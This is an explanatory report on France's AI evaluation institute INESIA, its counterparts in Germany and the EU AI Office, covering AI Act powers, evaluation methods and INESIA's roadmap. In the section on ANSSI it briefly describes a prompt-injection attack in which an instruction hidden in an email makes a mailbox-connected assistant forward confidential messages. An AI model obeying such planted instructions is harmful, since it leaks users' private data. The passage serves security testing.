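# France's INESIA, other national AI evaluation bodies in the EU, and the EU AI Office

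## What AI evaluation bodies do, and how the AI Act divides powers between Brussels and the member states

INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, is the French state's institute for testing advanced AI models. The government launched it on 31 January 2025 as a federation of four existing public bodies. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create a similar institute, and the government announced the founding of AISI Germany on 31 August. Neither institute has regulatory powers. The EU AI Office in Brussels holds those powers, as the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products.

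Several public teams in Europe want to test the same few models, but only one can legally demand access. The national teams may give Europe testing capacity that Brussels lacks. They may also mean that several technical bodies represent Europe in international forums where one could have. Which of these is happening depends on how testing works and what the law allows.

### How a model evaluation works

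A model evaluation is a test of an AI model to find out what it can do, how it fails and how well its safeguards hold. The testers first choose a risk. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, list the risks under discussion in Germany: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, meaning a model that acts outside human direction. These are too vague to test, so the testers have to narrow the one they choose to a claim that could turn out false, for example that a model with a command line and twelve hours can get from an ordinary office account to the administrator's account on a simulated company network.

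The next step is to build the task set, a collection of exercises that stand in for the risk. For the network example, engineers might build a few dozen simulated networks of increasing difficulty and hide in each a string of characters that the model can read only by breaking in. Most of the exercises have to stay secret, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, and if an exercise is in the training data, a success may reflect memory as much as skill. Designing good exercises also requires experts, and those who specialize in network intrusion or nerve agents often work for the state.

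What testers can measure depends on their level of access to the model. Through the public interface that customers use, they test the model with its safeguards, which include the refusals the developer trained into it and the filters that screen requests and answers. A failure is then ambiguous, because the model may be unable to do the task or may be refusing to do it. If the developer supplies a version without safeguards, testers can measure the ability by itself, then return to the safeguarded version to see how hard the safeguards are to get around. Access to the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that make up the model, allows the most. Testers who have the weights can retrain the model on a narrow subject, examine its internal activity while it works, and run it on their own machines. Running it on their own machines matters a good deal to a security agency,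 because the developer may be able to read every test question sent to its servers.

The number of runs also matters, because models' answers are partly random and the same model can fail an exercise once and solve it on the next attempt. If a model succeeds in 3 runs out of 10, the observed rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 11% to 60%. With 30 successes out of 100, it narrows to roughly 22% to 40%. Even 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. A low success rate can still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 92% for *p* = 5% and *k* = 50. Long exercises are expensive in computing time, so a poorly funded institute may well cut the number of runs first.

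Scoring the network exercise is easy because a program checks whether the model found the hidden string. Advice on growing a pathogen can't be checked this way, so experts grade the answers against a list of the points that a correct protocol needs, or a second model grades them and experts check a sample. The testers also want a baseline, such as the results of human novices or professionals on the same tasks, and somebody has to decide which score is alarming. Two competent teams can make each of these choices differently and publish different verdicts on the same model.

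A high score is also stronger evidence than a low one. It shows that the model can do the task, whereas a low score may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions.

### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without regulatory powers. Some governments, including those of Britain and Germany, put "security" in the name. The closest thing to an agreed description of these institutes' work is the Seoul Statement of Intent of 2024, which, as quoted by Pralle and colleagues, covers research, testing and guidance for "commercially and publicly available AI systems". Read literally, this excludes models that have not yet been released, even though warnings are most useful before release.

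A regulator can demand documents, order changes and impose fines, whereas an institute has to ask for access and can only test what it gets and advise. According to Pralle and colleagues, interest groups in Germany wanted the new institute clearly separate from the country's regulators so that developers would cooperate with it on a basis of trust. The federal cybersecurity office has since confirmed that the institute will do no regulation or market surveillance. A company will plausibly be more willing to show an unreleased model to people who cannot fine it, but it can also withdraw that access at any time.

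The French institute is not a regulator either. The trade publication LeMagIT, in *INESIA* (2025), pointed out at the launch that INESIA has no legal status of its own and would mainly issue advisory opinions. The AI Office is harder to classify because it is a regulator by law but, as LeMagIT also noted, represents the European Union in the international network of safety institutes. There it works alongside bodies that appeal to developers because they cannot propose fines, which the Office may one day do.

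### What Brussels supervises and what the capitals supervise

The AI Act separates models from systems. A model is the trained engine, and a system is the finished thing that people use, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. Lawmakers redrew the division of supervision in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A law firm's marked-up text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has the whole Act with the changes worked in. The division now looks like this:

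| Object | Supervisor | Article |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | The Commission alone, through the AI Office | 88 |
| Systems from the same company or group as the model beneath them | The AI Office alone, with sectoral exceptions | 75(1)(a) |
| Systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms or search engines | The AI Office alone | 75(1)(b) |
| Other AI systems | National market surveillance authorities, with special rules for some products and for EU institutions | 70, 74 |
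| Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Nobody under the Act | 2(3) |

For models, the Commission has exclusive powers under Article 88 and must entrust the work to the AI Office. Article 3(47) defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so the two are legally the same body. A national authority cannot itself open a case against a model's provider, but it can ask the Commission to use these powers where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks.

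Under Article 91, the Commission may require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to judge compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, the committee of member states. It may do so to check compliance if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. To investigate systemic risk, the Office does not first have to find the documents insufficient. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request mitigation under Article 93. That article also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

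It was initially unclear how much access the Office could demand, because the Act mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled most of this. It lists interface access, internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. Access may match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot obstruct a test by responding slowly, and can have the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, had welcomed the broad access powers in the draft. The rules entered into force on 10 August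 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

On paper, this is more than any voluntary institute can count on. But the Commission's chapter on evaluations has only three articles, one on its right of access to the model and two on outside experts. It sets no rules for task sets, numbers of runs or scoring, which leaves the method to whoever does the testing.

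The rules on pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before it is generally available, are less clear. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market. The AI Office therefore seems to have no general right to examine models in development, although the European Commission's July rules provide for an urgent order to keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of an infringement. The AI Office may depend on developers' goodwill for early access about as much as French or German authorities do.

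Every member state must have at least one market surveillance authority to enforce the Act's rules on AI systems placed on the market, and must give it adequate staff, money and infrastructure. For high-risk systems, these authorities can see documentation and training data, and can see source code if they need it to assess conformity and other ways of checking have failed. In 2026 they lost their share in supervising the most prominent products. The AI Office could already supervise a system whose maker also built the underlying model, but the Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to companies in the same group. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026. The AI Office now normally supervises a chatbot from the company that trained the model, while the French authorities supervise a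 recruitment tool that a French software firm builds on that model. National authorities also still supervise systems in several sensitive fields, including regulated products, financial institutions, law enforcement and the administration of justice.

The AI Office and national authorities still depend on each other. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can send a reasoned request to the Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. If the authority suspects a problem with a product that only the Office may supervise, it can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office must answer within four months. National authorities must in turn assist the Office, including with inspections on their territory.

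Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect member states' competences in national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. A state can therefore have its cyber agency test a commercial model for its implications for the country's defences without asking Brussels. The AI Office may be evaluating the same model at the same time, but the Act does not appear to oblige the state to share its own assessment. This is probably the strongest legal footing that national institutes have.

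### How national expertise can reach the AI Office

The European Union's Omnibus added a clause requiring that the AI Office have adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the clause does not guarantee any particular sum. The Office therefore has reason to look for help, and the Act contains four formal routes through which it could get it.

The scientific panel has made the clearest progress. Under Article 68, it advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, including how to evaluate them, and sends it a "qualified alert" if a model appears to pose a concrete risk at Union level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) capped the panel at 60 experts, with one to three nationals from each EU or associated EEA state where suitable applicants exist. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific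 Panel of Independent Experts*, the call for applications ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025. All 60 experts were appointed on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

Despite the quotas, the panel's experts serve in their personal capacity, not as national delegates. They serve for two years, take no instructions, and may not delegate their work. They also don't have to come from the member states' own institutions. According to the University of Cambridge, the 60 experts include three current and two former members of one of its research centres. A test result from INESIA could be passed on through the panel if a member knew of it, was free to use it, and persuaded enough colleagues. An alert needs a simple majority, 31 of the 60, and a request for information from a provider needs the support of a third of the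 panel. This route seems nearly useless for secret results. Article 69 also lets member states call on the panel's experts for their own enforcement, paying the same rates as the Commission.

Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to carry out testing tasks and give technical or scientific advice to the Commission, the AI Board or national authorities on request. A public laboratory in a member state would be a natural candidate. The recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures* says the aim is to reinforce the member states' capacities, so the drafters seem to have been more concerned about weak national authorities than about a weak AI Office. No designation has been found.

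Appointment as an independent expert for a particular evaluation, under Article 92(2), comes closest to what a national institute does. The European Commission's 2026 rules allow it to appoint experts from a standing list, directly from the scientific panel, or through a procedure under the EU's financial rules. The rules mention an expert's ownership, governance and personnel, which suggests that an organisation can be an expert too. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must take into account any contracts with the provider under evaluation, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. A national institute that gets its models through agreements with developers has such contracts to declare. They don't automatically disqualify it, but the access that makes the institute valuable could also count against it, and the provider may raise the objection. No appointment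 under this article has become public, which is unsurprising because the rules date from August 2026.

The AI Board has one representative per member state. The AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat. The Board advises on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, helps develop benchmarks, gives opinions on qualified alerts and advises the Commission on international matters. It can also invite national bodies case by case. A government could therefore present its institute's findings to the Board or bring the institute to a meeting. The Commission had already consulted the Board on the size of the scientific panel before March 2025, but nothing public shows that a national test result has ever passed through it.

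Two similar arrangements do not provide further routes. The first is Article 75a, new in 2026, which lets the AI Office borrow experts and whole investigative teams from national competent authorities, with their consent, or have a national authority investigate on its behalf. It applies only to AI systems under the Office's supervision and only to designated authorities, and the articles on models contain no equivalent. Without these limits, it would be well suited to pooling testers. The second is the Code of Practice, which providers can use to show compliance with the rules on models, and which provides for external evaluators. The European Commission has held a workshop on the qualifications these evaluators should have, and it kept the evaluators distinct from both the panel and the Article 92 experts.

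### What would count as added capacity, and what as a split voice

A national institute adds to Europe's capacity if it has something that Brussels lacks and can use, and both conditions can be checked. Tests are the most visible example. An institute might publish an evaluation of a risk, a language or a model that the AI Office has not covered, or repeat an evaluation with enough further runs to narrow the uncertainty. Staff count if they add to the total, but if Paris, Berlin and Brussels all recruit from the same small pool of specialists, one team's growth may partly come at the expense of the others. Access counts where a developer has given a national body a model, or a version without safeguards, that the AI Office could not get. States have the clearest natural advantage in classified knowledge, because their security services know what real attackers can already do, but this knowledge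 is also the hardest to share.

Evidence that the EU uses national institutes' work would be an institute's appointment under Article 92, staff on loan, a joint report, or an AI Office decision that relies on a national test. Without something of this kind, a good French evaluation adds to France's capacity, but Europe gains only what anyone can learn from the published version.

Divisions among European bodies could appear in several ways. The bodies might take rival positions at the same international meeting, or some governments might sign a text that others or the Commission decline. Institutes might promote test methods that don't produce comparable results. A developer might agree to give one national government access to a model on terms that exclude the others. Division is clearer if a developer or foreign government could get from one European body what another has refused. The presence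 of several European delegations at a meeting is weak evidence by itself, because they may all argue the same case.

Access deals can belong on both lists. If a company lets one national institute test a restricted model but delays access for the AI Office, Europe gets a test it would not otherwise have had, but the company has chosen which European body it deals with. Which matters more depends on whether the institute may pass on its findings.

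## 2023 to January 2025, from the first commitments to the creation of INESIA

France was promised pre-release access to AI models more than a year before it created INESIA. At the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, eight AI companies agreed to let ten countries and the EU test their models before release, according to *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), a paper by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne. France was one of the ten countries, and the French developer Mistral AI was one of the companies. The commitment was probably looser than "agreed" suggests, since the official record is a chair's statement summarizing a session's conclusions. Governments also needed people who could run the tests before they could use this access.

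Britain launched the world's first AI safety institute at the same summit, according to a later UK government press release. By May 2024, the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes too, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. France, Germany, Italy and Australia still had nothing similar in July 2024, LeMagIT reported. France launched INESIA about fifteen months after Britain launched its institute.

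No official explanation for the delay has been found. France's work on the AI Act probably accounts for part of it. According to Institut Montaigne's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023), France introduced the term "general-purpose AI" into the draft law during its presidency of the EU Council. Britain and the United States, which weren't preparing binding rules of this kind, funded testing instead. The French may also have been less alarmed about AI. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a panel of government advisers, wrote in 2024 that talk of existential risk had prevailed at the British summit, while France had stressed the technology's benefits as well as its risks. People in Paris also disagreed about what kind of body the country needed.

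### An AI authority or a shared pool of experts

In April 2023 Institut Montaigne made a mainly industrial case for France to specialise in safe and trustworthy AI, arguing that the United States and China had a lead that Europe would struggle to close. It asked for €100 million for a project to build such systems, and about €1 million for two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). One would measure general performance and could help decide which systems counted as general-purpose under the AI Act. The other would measure trustworthiness.

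Three more of its ten recommendations were for a "future French AI regulator" to do a trial run of the audits that the AI Act would require, set up a test environment where companies could check their compliance without legal consequences, and keep a database of AI failures. This regulator might be the data protection authority (CNIL) or another existing institution, perhaps sharing staff with the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI). None of the ten recommendations proposed an evaluation centre. In its next paper the think tank described these recommendations, somewhat generously, as an earlier call for a French AI authority.

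Institut Montaigne's next paper, published in January 2024, was more urgent. It argued that France was now behind and should open an evaluation centre in the first half of the year. The centre would test the most advanced models with the access promised at Bletchley, and keep the intelligence services informed about risks to national security. It would also coordinate the French position on technical standards and help companies comply with the AI Act. The paper suggested LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, as a possible host. LNE already had about fifteen people evaluating AI, and researchers from Inria, the national institute for digital science, and two other public research bodies would support it. The centre would need at least ten posts to help companies and another 40 to 50 for evaluation.

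In a second stage, Parliament would turn the centre into an independent authority that also regulated. Institut Montaigne argued that governments want to lead in AI themselves, and so may play down the risks or stop paying for tests. It therefore preferred an independent body to an agency attached to the government, such as ANSSI. Its model was nuclear safety, where France had a regulator with a budget of €68 million and a separate expert institute with a budget of €288 million, although it conceded that the comparison was limited.

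The second stage had a legal problem because the authority was supposed to regulate large general-purpose models directly, and the AI Act was about to give that job to the European Commission. Negotiators had reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023. The evaluation centre did not have this problem because it needed no legal powers.

Two months later, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which advised the government, opposed a single authority. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had announced the commission in September 2023. Anne Bouverot, whom Institut Montaigne had also consulted, and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired it and delivered its 25 proposals on 13 March 2024, according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. The commission wanted the authorities closest to each market to supervise AI there, with a stronger shared pool of evaluation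 expertise. It argued that putting everything into one body, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", would make the French system less resilient and keep the sectoral authorities from developing their own skills.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the French Artificial Intelligence Commission had product testing in mind. Its examples include an X-ray machine that uses AI and recruitment software, where tests have to show that the product is reliable and unbiased enough to sell. Institut Montaigne also wanted to know whether the most powerful models could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A shared pool of experts suits product testing well, but is less clearly suited to testing for these dangers, which requires negotiating access with a handful of companies and keeping a specialised team together.

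The panel estimated that its recommendation on evaluation would cost €15 million over five years, in a plan worth €27 billion. That is €3 million a year, to be spread over a public and private "ecosystem". Assuming a total cost of €100,000 a year per post, Institut Montaigne's 50 to 60 posts alone would have cost €5 million to €6 million a year. According to Institut Montaigne, the British institute had £100 million a year.

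### What the Seoul statement committed its signatories to

On 21 May 2024, at the second AI summit, the ten countries and the EU that had been promised access at Bletchley backed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, published by the UK government (2024). The statement contains almost no obligations. It sets no deadline or budget and does not require signatories to create an institute. Signatories "commend" the creation of safety institutes and express a "shared ambition" to develop an international network among key partners. Practical steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations, and setting up common technical resources.

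The Seoul Declaration, to which the statement is an annex, is just as flexible. In the version published by the UK government, its signatories support efforts to create or expand safety institutes, "research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". France could have said that it was already doing this through Inria and LNE.

Political expectations went further than the text. The UK government announced that the countries had committed to launching the network together, and LeMagIT later treated INESIA as fulfilling a French commitment. France still had no institute when the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. The French digital minister, Clara Chappaz, attended the welcome evening and then visited American technology companies, according to her published diary.

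For Europe, the list of signatories mattered more than the promises. France, Germany and Italy each signed in their own name alongside the EU. The statement has no rule on how the EU and its member states should divide the work, or on who speaks for Europe if they disagree. A separate French or German seat was therefore conceivable before either country had an institute to fill it. The signatories also said they would promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods. If they do, European institutes could at least compare their results, whoever holds the seats.

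### The last months before the launch

French preparations had begun by then. A few days after Seoul, LNE and Inria signed a framework agreement on AI evaluation to design tests, build the infrastructure to run them and develop benchmarks. LeMagIT noted that American laboratories and the developers themselves ran most such benchmarks at the time. According to *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an Inria interview from around the time of INESIA's launch, Inria had been working on these questions for over a year with LNE, ANSSI and PEReN, a government service of experts on digital regulation. These four bodies became INESIA.

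Parliament's technology assessment office, OPECST, published its views in November 2024. The governing bureaux of both chambers had asked it in July 2023 to study generative AI, a joint request that the office's president called rare (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 198*, 2024). In *ChatGPT, et après*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) compared the French AI strategy with nearly twenty others and made 18 recommendations, five of them for the coming Paris summit. On security, they asked for better-protected models, risk analysis and cybersecurity training for developers. They considered human-level general AI an uncertain hypothesis with fragile scientific foundations.

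Sabatou and colleagues titled their chapter on French AI policy "en demi-teinte" (roughly "a mixed picture") and described the government's strategy since 2017 as slow to get going. Their report is unlikely to have shaped INESIA much, since INESIA launched nine weeks later and the four bodies were already working together.

### The founding decision of 31 January 2025

The government announced the institute ten days before the Paris summit opened, probably because of the summit. According to the announcement, reprinted by the trade site Decideo, two offices direct INESIA together: the general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), acting for the prime minister, and the directorate general for enterprise (DGE), part of the economy ministry. They are to organise the work of researchers and engineers from ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN without creating a new legal structure.

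Each of the two offices already had an administrative link to one of the members. ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN, and the DGE handles PEReN's administration and finances.

INESIA's three missions are to analyse systemic risks in the field of national security, support the implementation of AI regulation, and evaluate the performance and reliability of AI models. The government did not assign these missions to particular members, but LeMagIT guessed that ANSSI would take national security, PEReN the technical side of regulation, and LNE and Inria the evaluation of models.

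In the same text, the government names the AI Office as one of INESIA's partners in the international network, alongside Canada, Japan, Kenya and others, but does not say how French test results should reach the Office. The government also oversold INESIA's novelty when the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle called it "une première en Europe" (a European first) in *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). Britain's institute was already over a year old, so the claim can only be true of national institutes inside the EU.

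INESIA resembles the evaluation centre that Institut Montaigne had wanted in its membership, but not in how it is run:

| Body | Where it sits | Legal form | Resources stated at the time | Regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institut Montaigne's evaluation centre | LNE suggested | Part of an existing body | At least 50 posts requested | No |
| Institut Montaigne's later AI authority | On its own | Independent authority created by law | Those of the centre | Yes |
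| INESIA | Under the SGDSN and the DGE | None of its own | None in the founding announcement | No |
| British institute | Science and technology ministry | Part of a ministry | £100 million a year | No |
| American institute | NIST, the federal standards agency | Part of an agency | No budget announced by January 2024 | No |

Like INESIA, the British and American institutes were not separate legal persons. But each had one parent organisation that could hire staff, sign contracts and set priorities. INESIA has two directing offices and four members, all of which had other work before it existed.

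### For and against a federation

France missed Institut Montaigne's deadline by seven months, although the federation required no new law, only the agreement of bodies that already belonged to the state. The delay weakens the argument that a federation was faster to set up than an independent authority, which would have needed an act of Parliament. Institut Montaigne itself had accepted that creating such an authority would take many steps.

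The members also brought experience that a new agency would have taken years to build. LNE had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems (LNE, 2025). ANSSI knew how real attackers work, and Inria had the researchers. But experience in testing AI systems doesn't automatically carry over to the largest models. In January 2024, Institut Montaigne had reviewed the work of LNE, ANSSI and other French bodies and concluded that none of it covered testing large general-purpose models, and that these bodies lacked the staff and money to start. Coordinating such teams through a federation doesn't give them more staff.

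The third argument for the federation is that France avoided creating a rival regulator, and on this point the choice looks clearly right. A French AI authority would have had to compete for jurisdiction with both the sectoral authorities and Brussels, whereas a technical federation can in principle help all of them.

The objections to it are mostly about who makes decisions. There is no director or budget in the founding announcement. If ANSSI needs its best engineers to respond to a cyberattack on a hospital in the same week that a developer offers a new model for testing, ANSSI's management will presumably decide where they work. Access agreements are also awkward because a body without legal personality can't sign a contract. One of the members or the state has to sign for it, and the other members may then need permission to see the results. A good coordinator could solve these problems,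 but only by persuasion.

INESIA's independence is also a concern, because it answers to the prime minister's security secretariat and to the part of the economy ministry that promotes French business. This is close to the arrangement Institut Montaigne had warned against. In the announcement, the government presents INESIA as a decisive step towards making France a world leader in AI. Chappaz, quoted by InDiplomacy, said it would help "build trust" so that everyone could use AI with confidence. These reporting lines and ambitions could matter if INESIA's engineers one day find something alarming in a French model and have to publish it through a ministry that wants the model to sell, although this doesn't mean they would soften the result.

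Around the time of the launch, LeMagIT thought INESIA's role was less crucial than the government's communication implied, and described the institute partly as a way for France to be represented abroad. It also found the federation logical, even if it reflected the many layers of the French administration. This assessment seems fair given the founding text, since the government had named the institute's members and missions but had not said what it would test first or who would fund it. LeMagIT added that France still had to work out how INESIA would deal with CNIL, foreign institutes and civil society. The American model also looked uncertain, because Donald Trump had just ordered the repeal of the decree that gave NIST its AI mission.

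## 2025 and 2026, INESIA's members, means and work programme

INESIA had no published work programme in its first year. Its members were active in 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*, but they set out their priorities only in February 2026, in a roadmap for 2026 and 2027. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister responsible for AI, said that France was giving itself the means to evaluate and secure the most advanced systems. Those means are much harder to identify than the projects, and most of what INESIA can do still comes from skills that its four members had before it existed.

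These skills suit INESIA's remit better than the label "AI safety institute" suggests. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the AI programme at Inria, said in early 2025 that INESIA differs from its foreign counterparts because it works under the AI Act and covers all the types of system the Act regulates, including those that are neither generative nor advanced. He expected it to supply metrics and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applications. A good part of INESIA's work therefore has little to do with frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models.

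### What each member can test

ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how intruders work and how products fail under attack. This knowledge is useful for two different kinds of AI test. In one, testers attack an AI product, for example by hiding an instruction in an email so that an assistant with access to the mailbox forwards confidential messages. In the other, a model attacks a simulated network and testers measure how far it gets. ANSSI's known AI work is mostly about attacks on products, and no public ANSSI test of a frontier model's own hacking ability has been found. The agency would have good reasons to keep such a test secret, so the lack of a publication is weaker evidence that no test exists than it would be for a university laboratory.

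ANSSI also has contacts among the regulators that INESIA is supposed to help. In its activity report for 2025, ANSSI (2026) lists the data protection authority, the competition authority and the financial supervisors among the institutions it deals with.

Inria contributes researchers and has a coordinating role that the other members lack. As the state's "programme agency" for digital research, it leads INESIA's research programme and can bring universities into it. Karteek Alahari, one of its deputy scientific directors, said in the same interview that research teams around the world were studying AI evaluation, but "without an organized movement".

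In 2025, Inria was also preparing a public ranking of large language models on tasks in French, with LNE, GENCI (the supercomputing body), Hugging Face (a platform for sharing models) and the national AI coordination office. Some of the questions came from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam. The ranking is useful to a school or company that needs a model with good French, and foreign institutes have little reason to build one. But if the questions come from past papers, many models have probably been trained on them. The scores also don't show whether a model is dangerous, for example whether it can help to write malware.

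The ranking is also the most concrete joint project LNE and Inria have described since signing their 2024 agreement on AI evaluation. No budget, staff number or list of completed tests has been found for the programme under that agreement. INESIA has probably absorbed most of the programme, since Le Voyer presented the institute as a way to give the members' existing bilateral agreements a common strategy.

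LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, has by far the most experience by number of tests. Its 1,500 evaluations over 15 years come to about 100 a year. Institut Montaigne counted about fifteen evaluators there in early 2024. At that size, each person would complete one evaluation every seven or eight weeks, although the team was presumably smaller at first. This pace is plausible for narrow AI systems, which perform a single task. To test a speech recogniser, for example, a laboratory can play it recordings with known transcripts and count the mistakes.

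Some of this carries over to frontier models. Metrology laboratories routinely state their uncertainty and write protocols that other laboratories can repeat, and the field badly needs both habits. But while the maker of a speech recogniser can tell LNE what the product is supposed to do, nobody can list everything a new general-purpose model can do, so testers have to look for abilities that the developer may not know about.

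PEReN, the economy ministry's group of experts on digital regulation, helps regulators examine online platforms. The best-described work in this area is RegalIA, an Inria project that started in 2020 and cooperates with PEReN. Its researchers build tools to infer how the algorithms of Amazon, Booking.com or Airbnb set prices and rank offers, and public bodies such as the Court of Auditors have asked for the project's help. An auditor can, for instance, pose as many different customers, send the same request while changing one detail at a time, and compare the prices, all without the platform's cooperation or knowledge.

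Testing a closed model through its public interface is similar work, so PEReN may be the member best prepared to test a model whose developer refuses to help. However, such tests can't separate the model's abilities from the effects of its safeguards.

In January 2024, Institut Montaigne found that none of the French bodies it reviewed had tested large general-purpose models. That finding is now out of date, if only because France has since joined tests with other institutes. But we found no evaluation of a frontier model's dangerous abilities that INESIA ran on its own.

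### The roadmap for 2026 and 2027

The roadmap has eleven projects in three thematic groups and a cross-cutting strand. According to LeMagIT, four are in the group on support for regulation and three are in the group on systemic risks, which leaves a total of four for the group on performance and reliability and the cross-cutting strand.

| Group | Work planned | Who does it | Progress reported in February 2026 |
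|---|---|---|---|
| Support for regulation | Evaluation tools for national regulators | Not specified | None |
| Support for regulation | Quarterly meetings on changes in how the AI Act applies | DGE | None |
| Support for regulation | Reference library for testing detectors of AI-generated content | ANSSI and PEReN, with Viginum | None |
| Support for regulation | SEPIA, security evaluation of AI products | ANSSI, Inria and LNE, with outside partners | Running since 2025; list of known attacks in progress |
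| Systemic risks | Independent evidence on systemic risks | Not specified | None |
| Systemic risks | Evaluation of agents | Not specified | None |
| Systemic risks | France's place in the international network | Not specified | France already a member |
| Performance and reliability | Open challenges on specific evaluation tasks | Not specified | Details still unclear |
| Cross-cutting | Shared test infrastructure, research monitoring, annual scientific meetings | A working group | None |

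No public account of a finished product from any of these projects has been found. Some products may still exist, because members could give a tool to a regulator without announcing it. LeMagIT complained that the government had published no dates for the most important deliverables, so outsiders can't tell whether INESIA is behind schedule.

The tools for national regulators have the most obvious users. France designated at least 16 authorities in September 2025 to enforce the AI Act, and few of them are likely to have their own AI testers. An authority that wanted to check whether a recruitment tool disadvantages older applicants could submit applications that are identical except for the date of birth and compare how often the tool recommends each group. To tell a 50% rate from a 45% rate at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it would need roughly 1,600 applications per group.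 A program can generate and send these in an afternoon, and it would make little sense for 16 authorities to write that program separately.

A tool of this kind can measure a difference, but regulators and companies need technical standards to decide how large a difference is acceptable. In early 2026, Digital Europe, a business association whose members include Google, Meta and SAP, protested that the standards would not be ready, though it had an interest in saying so because it wanted a delay. The rules on high-risk systems were then due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus has since moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives INESIA considerably more time than it had when it adopted the roadmap. Even in February, LeMagIT wrote that the institute was no longer really late, partly because France had been slow to choose its authorities.

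The reference library is for testing detectors, programs meant to identify machine-made text, images, recordings and video. ANSSI and PEReN are to build it as open source with help from Viginum, the state service that looks for foreign manipulation online. Detectors need independent testing because a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose a detector catches 95% of generated images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If half the images in a test are generated, 95% of the images it flags are generated. On a social network where only 2% of images are generated, that share falls to about 28%, and the rest of the flagged images are real photographs that people posted. With a common library, regulators could measure both error rates on the same material and work out what they mean for a given platform.

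LeMagIT expected the test material to be public content, probably from social networks. This would make the tests realistic, because platforms compress and resize uploads. But nobody can be sure which of these images are real, so the library would also need material of known origin. It would need regular additions as well, since a detector that recognises images generated in 2026 may miss those from a later generator. If ANSSI and PEReN keep it up to date, the library could be one of the few French products that the AI Office can use without permission.

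SEPIA (*SEcurité des Produits IA*) is further along. ANSSI leads it, and the outside partners are AMIAD (the defence ministry's AI agency) and the CESTI (laboratories that ANSSI licenses to test the security of digital products). The teams first list known attacks on AI systems, then countermeasures. They also have to develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a product as an intruder would. Outside auditors are supposed to carry out these tests, and LeMagIT thought ANSSI would probably certify the auditors.

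France already certifies products such as smart cards in a similar way. The manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to test the product against a written list of security claims, and ANSSI checks the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. Applying this approach to AI is the clearest answer on the roadmap to a shortage of staff. If it works, a few ANSSI engineers could set the method and many outside testers could apply it, so France's testing capacity would no longer depend on the size of INESIA's own teams.

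AI products are harder to certify than smart cards, which change little after certification, because an AI product can change whenever its provider updates the underlying model. Attacks on language models also tend to work only some of the time, so a useful certificate would have to state which version the testers attacked and how many attempts they made.

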